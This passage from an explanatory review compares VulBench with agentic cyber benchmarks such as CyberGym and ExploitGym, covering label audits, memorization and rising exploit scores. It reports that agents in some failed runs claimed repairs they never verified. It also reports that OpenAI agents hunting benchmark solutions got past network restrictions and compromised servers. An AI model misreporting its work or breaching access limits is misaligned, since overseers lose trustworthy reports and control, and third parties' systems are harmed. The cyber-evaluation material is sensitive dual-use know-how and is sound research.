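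Length could explain part of that advantage, because the repaired version is longer in 87.5% of the pairs. On 564 pairs of nearly equal length, the probes still had a median of 78% across 67 models, compared with 64% for a classifier based on word frequencies. On 125 pairs where the repair removed code, the median fell to 55%. Security fixes often add code, such as an extra check, and the probes seem to detect signs of these additions, which is not the same as understanding the flaw.

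So the text contains usable information that the models' verdicts don't reflect, but it is unclear how much. The probes were trained on labeled pairs and only had to rank two versions of a function, which is easier than judging one function alone. Nobody measured how well people do on the same pairs.

The study tested no Gemini, GPT-6 or Claude 5 models. It used a single prompt and showed the models isolated functions, so its low scores don't measure what current models can do with a whole codebase.

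### Later audits of the labels

VulBench's main appeal is its hand-checked labels, and later audits confirm that the original datasets needed checking. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) had two security researchers examine 100 functions labeled "vulnerable" from each of three datasets. Only 39 of the functions from Big-Vul and 47 from Devign were actually the source of a vulnerability.

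*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) audited far more labels by running the code. An AI agent, Claude Opus 5.0, rebuilt the old version of each program and tried to construct an input that triggered the flaw. It then ran the same input on the repaired version and checked whether the fault came from the labeled function. This took about 20 minutes per function and cost about $60,000 in total.

One example is a commit to the compression library zstd that fixed CVE-2019-11922. The commit changed four functions, and Big-Vul lists all four as vulnerable. In three of them the change only added debugging messages, and the agent rejected those labels. It confirmed the fourth label after finding an input that made the program write one byte past the end of a 192-byte buffer, while the repaired version returned an error.

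| Dataset | Functions with the label "vulnerable" | Confirmed | Rejected | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 10,900 | 40.5% | 43.4% | 16.1% |
| PrimeVul | 6,004 | 92.2% | 1.4% | 6.3% |
| DiverseVul | 18,945 | 55.7% | 10.6% | 33.7% |

To reject a label, the agent had to run the disputed code and explain from the source why the label was wrong. Failing to trigger a flaw was not enough. Two of the study's authors reviewed a sample of 581 decisions without knowing the agent's conclusions, and they supported at least 90% of the decisions in every group.

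Bad labels can make a detector look much better than it is. Zhang and Chen trained LineVul on Big-Vul's original labels. Its F1 was 0.855 when tested against those labels and 0.594 against the corrected ones, though the correction also changed which functions were in the test.

Most of this concerns labels that VulBench doesn't use, but the audit also covers the 70 Big-Vul functions that Croft and colleagues had checked by hand, which VulBench reuses. The agent decided 63 of them and agreed with the human raters on 43. It rejected 11 labels that the raters had upheld, usually because the commit had another purpose, such as a mass clean-up. In the other nine cases, it confirmed a flaw in a function whose label the raters had rejected.

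If the agent was right every time, 20 of VulBench's 108 Big-Vul items have the wrong label. That count is probably too high, because the raters in the study by Risse and colleagues also considered those nine functions safe. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since VulValidate confirms any real flaw in the function, even if it isn't the one in the CVE entry. That rule seems better when a model only has to say whether code is vulnerable, because a model that spots a different flaw is still right. The two groups of human raters agreed on only 77% of these functions, so hand-checking does not settle every case either.

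The human studies differ more on Devign, where Croft and colleagues upheld 80% of the labels and Risse and colleagues upheld 47%. Risse and colleagues note that the earlier study could accept a function as vulnerable because that function called a vulnerable one, whereas they counted only the function at fault. They also suggest that the earlier figure includes functions labelled "safe", but all 70 functions in that sample were labelled "vulnerable". If the 47% rate holds for VulBench's 70 Devign functions, about 33 of them are vulnerable, compared with 56 at the 80% rate.

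Neither audit covers D2A, MAGMA or the CTF programs. The CTF flaws are deliberate, so labeling errors are less likely to affect GPT-4's CTF result than the real-world scores.

### Functions that cannot be judged alone

A correct label can still be impossible to infer from the code in the question. Risse and colleagues confirmed 151 vulnerable functions across their three datasets and found that none of the flaws could be identified from the function alone. Most of the flaws depended on what another function did or on which arguments the vulnerable function could receive.

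Their first example is from TensorFlow Lite, a machine-learning library. The function divides by a number called `num_splits` and crashes if that number is zero. This is a vulnerability only if a caller can pass a zero, and the callers are elsewhere in the program. The same problem affects functions labeled "safe". The researchers took 90 of these and, for 82 of them, invented a surrounding program that would make the function vulnerable.

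This standard is strict, since an experienced reviewer might reasonably flag an unchecked division without tracing every caller. VulBench's binary task doesn't let a model answer "vulnerable if the caller allows zero". The model has to choose yes or no, so its score depends on which answer it tends to give in doubtful cases. That could be one reason F1 follows the flag rate so closely.

Gao and colleagues attribute the models' weak results on real-world code to the need to understand the whole program. Their MAGMA experiment doesn't confirm this, because including related functions barely changed the scores. The 247 items from Devign, Big-Vul and D2A don't include related functions.

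### Earlier exposure and unfamiliar code

A model can also score well because its training data included the test problems or their solutions. VulBench's CTF problems come from a public platform, and contestants often publish their solutions. The CVE entries and the repairs are public too. Gao and colleagues report no check for contamination. Their sample prompt includes tcpdump's `beep_print` as a solved example, and they also report GPT-4's success on that function. They note that the code in the sample prompt is only illustrative.

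Memorization can't have helped GPT-4 much on real-world code, since the model barely separated vulnerable functions from clean ones. Its CTF score is harder to interpret. A comparison with problems published after GPT-4's training data ends would help, but the paper doesn't include one. Newer models have had more opportunity to memorize, since most of the pair sets that Cichoń and Dmitruk used are public and older than every model in their study. The low paired scores suggest that exposure alone does not give a model the right answers.

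The overlap between test and training data is more direct for CodeXGLUE and LineVul, and could have raised or lowered their scores. Croft and colleagues rejected 32 of the 70 Big-Vul labels, so a detector that had memorized the original labels would get those functions wrong in VulBench.

Such detectors may also have learned shortcuts. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only how often each word occurred in a function. Its F1 was 0.86 on Big-Vul and 0.62 on Devign, compared with 0.96 and 0.68 for the best published detector. A detector can therefore score well on either dataset with little understanding of code.

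Shortcuts of this kind tend to fail on code from other sources. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) built BenchVul, a test with 50 vulnerable and 50 repaired functions for each of 25 common types of weakness. They trained UniXcoder, a small code model, on Big-Vul. Its accuracy was 0.776 on held-out Big-Vul functions but 0.519 on BenchVul, where guessing gives 0.5. Its recall on BenchVul was 0.912 and its precision 0.511, so it flagged almost every function as vulnerable. Its accuracy was still only 0.552 when they restricted the test to C and C++.

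The same model reached 0.767 on BenchVul after training on TitanVul, a larger collection that the researchers filtered with language models, so better training data can evidently help. BenchVul also shows that function-level tests can be built from decidable items, since reviewers judged 253 of 275 sampled pairs to be genuine, self-contained and correctly labeled. But a language model wrote some of BenchVul's examples where real ones were scarce, and these written examples may be easier to detect than flaws in working software.

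Lu and Lagaisse (2025), in *From Lab to Reality*, reduced the risk of memorization by using new flaws. Their test, VentiVul, covers 200 CVEs in Linux and Chromium that became public in or after May 2025, after the release of the four open-weight language models in the study. They also tested LineVul and another trained detector. Most of the models failed to find the flaws reliably or to tell vulnerable functions from repaired ones.

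VentiVul also includes the other functions from the affected files, so only 263 of its 13,326 functions, or 2%, are labelled vulnerable. That share is closer to what a programmer faces when checking a file than VulBench's 17% or 46%. If GPT-4 caught 75% of the vulnerable functions in such files and flagged 28% of the clean ones, as it did on the CTF data, it would raise about 18 false alarms for every vulnerable function it caught.

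## How VulBench compares with other tests of cyber capability

### VulBench since 2023

VulBench has had little influence on later research. *Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering* covers 291 benchmarks and lists VulBench among about 60 for vulnerability detection. *BinMetric* (2025), a set of 1,000 questions about analysing compiled programs, cites the VulBench paper as an example of language models "excelling" at vulnerability detection. This overstates the paper's results, since GPT-4 missed 88% of the vulnerable real-world functions.

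A search found no studies that reran VulBench on newer models, though some may exist. The closest substitute is *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025), which tests whether models can identify vulnerable code in the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of Java test cases. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 had F1 scores above 0.83. The other models had high recall but fairly low precision, much like the models that flagged nearly everything in VulBench. But *OpenAnt* (2026) reports that the OWASP cases contain artifacts that let a model infer the type of flaw without analysing the code, so these scores are a poor guide to how GPT-5 would perform on VulBench.

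VulBench also hasn't been found in the system cards that AI companies publish to report a new model's abilities and risks, although nobody has searched every card in full. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 includes five cyber evaluations, but not VulBench. The companies now rely mainly on agentic tests, in which a model uses tools over many steps and is scored on whether the result works when run.

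### What counts as success

Cybench, an early agentic test, has 40 professional-level tasks from four hacking competitions. The agent has to break into the target and submit the hidden flag. VulBench also uses competition programs, but a model can get full credit without exploiting them. In *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) conclude that competition-based tests tend to overestimate what agents can do in real systems.

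*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 1,507 flaws in real software, taken from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects. The agent receives a project's code from before the repair and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. The researchers compile the program with sanitizers, checks that stop it with an error report when it misuses memory. An input counts only if it crashes the old version and causes no such crash in the repaired one. This is close to a paired test, except that the evidence comes from running the two versions.

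Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEC-bench Pro*, object that CyberGym's descriptions can name the vulnerable function, which a real bug hunter would not know. They also point out that CyberGym can reject a valid input if the developers' repair was incomplete, because an agent may trigger the same flaw with an input that still works on the repaired version. In their own test of 344 flaws in browser engines and the Linux kernel, a language model judges the evidence from the vulnerable, repaired and latest versions.

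*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is built from 920 flaws and gives the agent no description of them. The agent must find a flaw, trigger it and repair the code without breaking the developers' tests. The median project has 1,811 files and about 613,000 lines of code, and the median repair changes seven lines. An agent can succeed with a flaw other than the one on record, so the researchers also check whether its repair stops the original crash.

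A crash doesn't prove that an attacker could do anything useful with a flaw. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can exploit flaws, using 898 known ones. The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and must capture a flag that it can reach only by executing unauthorized code. A second AI agent checks whether the first used the intended flaw. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but used the intended flaw in only 157 cases.

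| Test | What the model starts with | What counts as success | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulBench | One or more functions, or a small program | A verdict that matches the answer key | 455 items |
| Cybench | A competition task | The correct flag | 40 tasks |
| CyberGym | A whole project and a description of a flaw | An input that crashes only the unrepaired version | 1,507 flaws |
| CyberGym-E2E | A whole project | A crash, a repair that stops it and passing tests | 920 flaws |
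| ExploitGym | A known flaw and an input that triggers it | A flag obtained through that flaw | 898 flaws |

### How quickly the scores rose

In the original CyberGym experiments, GPT-5 scored highest, with 22.0% using extended reasoning and 7.7% without it. *CyberGym*, a web page that summarizes Anthropic's results, lists scores of 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. According to CyberMaterial, an updated version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had reached 85.6% by June.

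Part of the rise may come from changes in the test setup. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) notes that Anthropic used its own non-public harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. The harness and settings can shift a score by several points, and Anthropic later revised the figure for Opus 4.6 to 74%, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Still, a revision of that size is far too small to explain a climb from 22% to over 80%.

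CyberGym-E2E is harder because the agent has to find the flaw without a description. The table shows results with a limit of 90 minutes and $10 per task, except for the row marked "no cap". The first two rows cover an initial set of 615 tasks, and the others cover all 920.

| Model | Repair alone, with the crash supplied | Triggered any flaw | Triggered and repaired a flaw, tests passed | Also fixed the flaw on record |
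|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.3% | 24.9% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 58.5% | 30.2% | 20.7% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cap | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |

The earlier models were much worse at finding and proving a flaw than at repairing one, but the gap had narrowed to about 21 points by GPT-5.4. A passing repair may still be shallow. Shi and colleagues found a few that only added a check where the program crashed and left the underlying mistake in place.

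On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 flaws (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%), with standard defences switched off and a two-hour limit. CyberMaterial reports 39.5% for the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, and noze reports 42.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. ExploitGym's makers told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of the flaws permit code execution in the default setting, so these scores are closer to the maximum possible than they appear.

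Epoch AI's analysis also explains why some observers saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, and models already scored close to the maximum on several of the tests in use. For example, *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, reports that Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100% on Cybench. On ExploitGym, however, Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times and Mythos Preview 157 times.

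A test can also stop being informative at scores well below 100%. Epoch AI notes that faulty questions can make higher scores impossible or a matter of luck. VulBench's real-world items may have this problem because their labels are doubtful and they lack context, so a better model won't necessarily score higher, even if current scores are low.

Memorization can also affect scores on agentic tests, since the flaws and their repairs are usually public. Shi and colleagues compared each model's scores on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended. Opus 4.5 scored 19.4% on the older flaws and 18.8% on the newer ones, which suggests that exposure mattered little. GPT-5.2 scored 21.7% and 13.0%. That difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.19), but it is too large to dismiss for that reason alone.

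According to noze, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of flaws in Google's JavaScript engine V8, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Memorization could explain some of the drop, but the new flaws could also be harder.

### What finds in live software can show

Searching for flaws that nobody has reported yet avoids the problem of published answers and does not depend on labels that researchers assigned in advance. Wang and colleagues found 34 previously unknown flaws while testing agents on CyberGym and in a wider search of 431 open-source projects. Lee and colleagues found two in V8 through their work on SEC-bench Pro, and Google paid a $20,000 bounty for one of them.

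Anthropic at first measured Mythos Preview this way too. Cheng and colleagues say that no public exploit test was hard enough when the model came out, so the company had it look for new flaws and then build exploits for them. Anthropic also gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model on a par with elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new classes of flaw. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and 262% in May.

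This is strong evidence that AI agents can find important flaws in large, maintained projects, but weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding them than its predecessors. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and searching much more would turn up more flaws even with an older model. The security company AISLE reports that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is easier than finding it in a whole project, so AISLE's result doesn't settle whether Mythos Preview was much better.

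Mythos Preview had more modest results on curl, a widely used and heavily audited library for transferring data, where it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found the flaws that Mythos Preview could find. But the model may also have missed flaws that the earlier tools missed.

Nobody can tell how many flaws a model misses in live software, because the total number is unknown. A hundred confirmed flaws could be nearly all of those in a project or a small fraction of them. Testers can measure recall only against known flaws, as in VulBench or MAGMA, and even then the figure can mislead. GPT-5.4 fixed the flaw on record in 22.2% of CyberGym-E2E tasks, but it was not told to find every flaw and could stop after proving a different one.

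### Why agents find flaws when verdicts are poor

The same model can score much lower when giving verdicts on code than on an agentic test. Claude Opus 4.8 got only 17.7% of Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs right. On a test that Anthropic built from OSS-Fuzz, where the model must find flaws in source code and exploit them, it triggered a crash 61.5% of the time, according to Epoch AI. Since both results come from one model, the gap can't be explained by newer models taking the agentic tests and older ones giving the verdicts. But the flaws and the scoring also differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of any one cause.

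One likely cause is that an agent can read the rest of the project, including a function's callers. The best models that Li and colleagues tested did fairly well when given enough context, though providing related functions hardly helped VulBench's models on MAGMA.

How an agent searches the project also seems to affect its success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 triggered a flaw in 18.1% of CyberGym-E2E tasks with Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, and in 9.3% with OpenHands, another harness. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to OpenHands loading entire files into the model's limited context window, whereas Claude Code searches for the relevant lines. That explanation is plausible, but the two harnesses differ in other ways too.

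An agent can also run the program to check a suspicion, which VulBench doesn't allow. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 82.3% of repair tasks when it had the crashing input and the error report, but on 19.2% when it had to find the flaw first. This shows that a confirmed crash makes the faulty code much easier to locate, though it doesn't isolate the effect of running code, because agents could do that in both settings. The check also has to come from outside the model, since in some failed runs agents reported successful repairs that they had never verified.

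Then there is the number of attempts. Suppose that one in ten of an agent's suspicions is right and that it can test each of them. If the suspicions are independent, ten of them give it a chance of

$$1-(1-0.1)^{10} \approx 0.65$$

of finding at least one real flaw. An agentic test would record a success. A function-level test would record nine false alarms for every correct flag, a precision of 0.1. The same judgement can therefore look hopeless in one test and quite useful in the other.

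Shi and colleagues' experiments support this in part. Without a cost limit, Opus 4.5 triggered and repaired a flaw in 13.9% of tasks after 30 minutes, 23.2% after 60 and 34.1% after 90. It gained slightly more in the last half hour than in the one before, although the researchers describe the returns as diminishing. Simply repeating attempts helped much less than allowing more time. Agents that failed a task usually failed it again in the same way, so their attempts were not independent. When the researchers restarted Opus 4.5 on its failed tasks with a summary of what had gone wrong, its overall success rate rose from 34.1% to 41.2%.

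Faulty labels also contribute to the gap, though the audits don't show how much of it they explain. CyberGym ran every triggering input on both versions of the program before accepting a flaw, which rules out most labelling errors.

None of these experiments separates the causes. A direct test would evaluate one model on the same set of confirmed flaws, first with the function alone, then with the function and its callers, then with the whole project to read, and finally with permission to run the project. There is good experimental evidence that more time and feedback help, but the relative weight of the other causes is conjecture until someone runs such a test.

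### What function-level tests can still do

VulBench is cheaper to run than agentic tests such as ExploitGym, on which GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task, or about $31,000 for one pass through the benchmark. A VulBench question usually needs a few thousand tokens and one short answer. This made it practical for Gao and colleagues to repeat every question and vary what the models saw, while few laboratories could afford to run as many variations of an agentic test.

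Function-level tests are also easier to contain, because the model only reads code and writes an answer. Agents need tools, which they may use in ways the testers didn't intend. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents, while looking for benchmark solutions, got past network restrictions and compromised servers belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

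Function-level tests can cover flaws that running a program would not reveal. CyberGym and CyberGym-E2E depend on sanitizers, which catch memory errors but miss most logic errors, such as a missing permission check. VulBench makes little use of this advantage because most of the flaws it tests for are also memory errors.

The best reason to keep tests like VulBench is that they count false alarms. Every CyberGym project contains a known flaw, so "no flaw" is never the right answer, and an agent loses only time and money when a suspicion proves wrong. But wrong reports are a burden on the people who maintain software. Curl's maintainers remarked on how few they got from Mythos Preview. It produced four for the entire library, which is far better than GPT-4 did on VulBench's competition programs, where it flagged about 28% of the clean functions. Epoch AI attributes this partly to Mythos Preview's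 skill with exploits, which helps it confirm that a flaw is real.

An agentic test could measure false alarms by including projects with no known flaws and counting every report an agent makes about them. Some of those reports might be correct, so someone would have to check each one. VulBench already has this problem with its negative examples.
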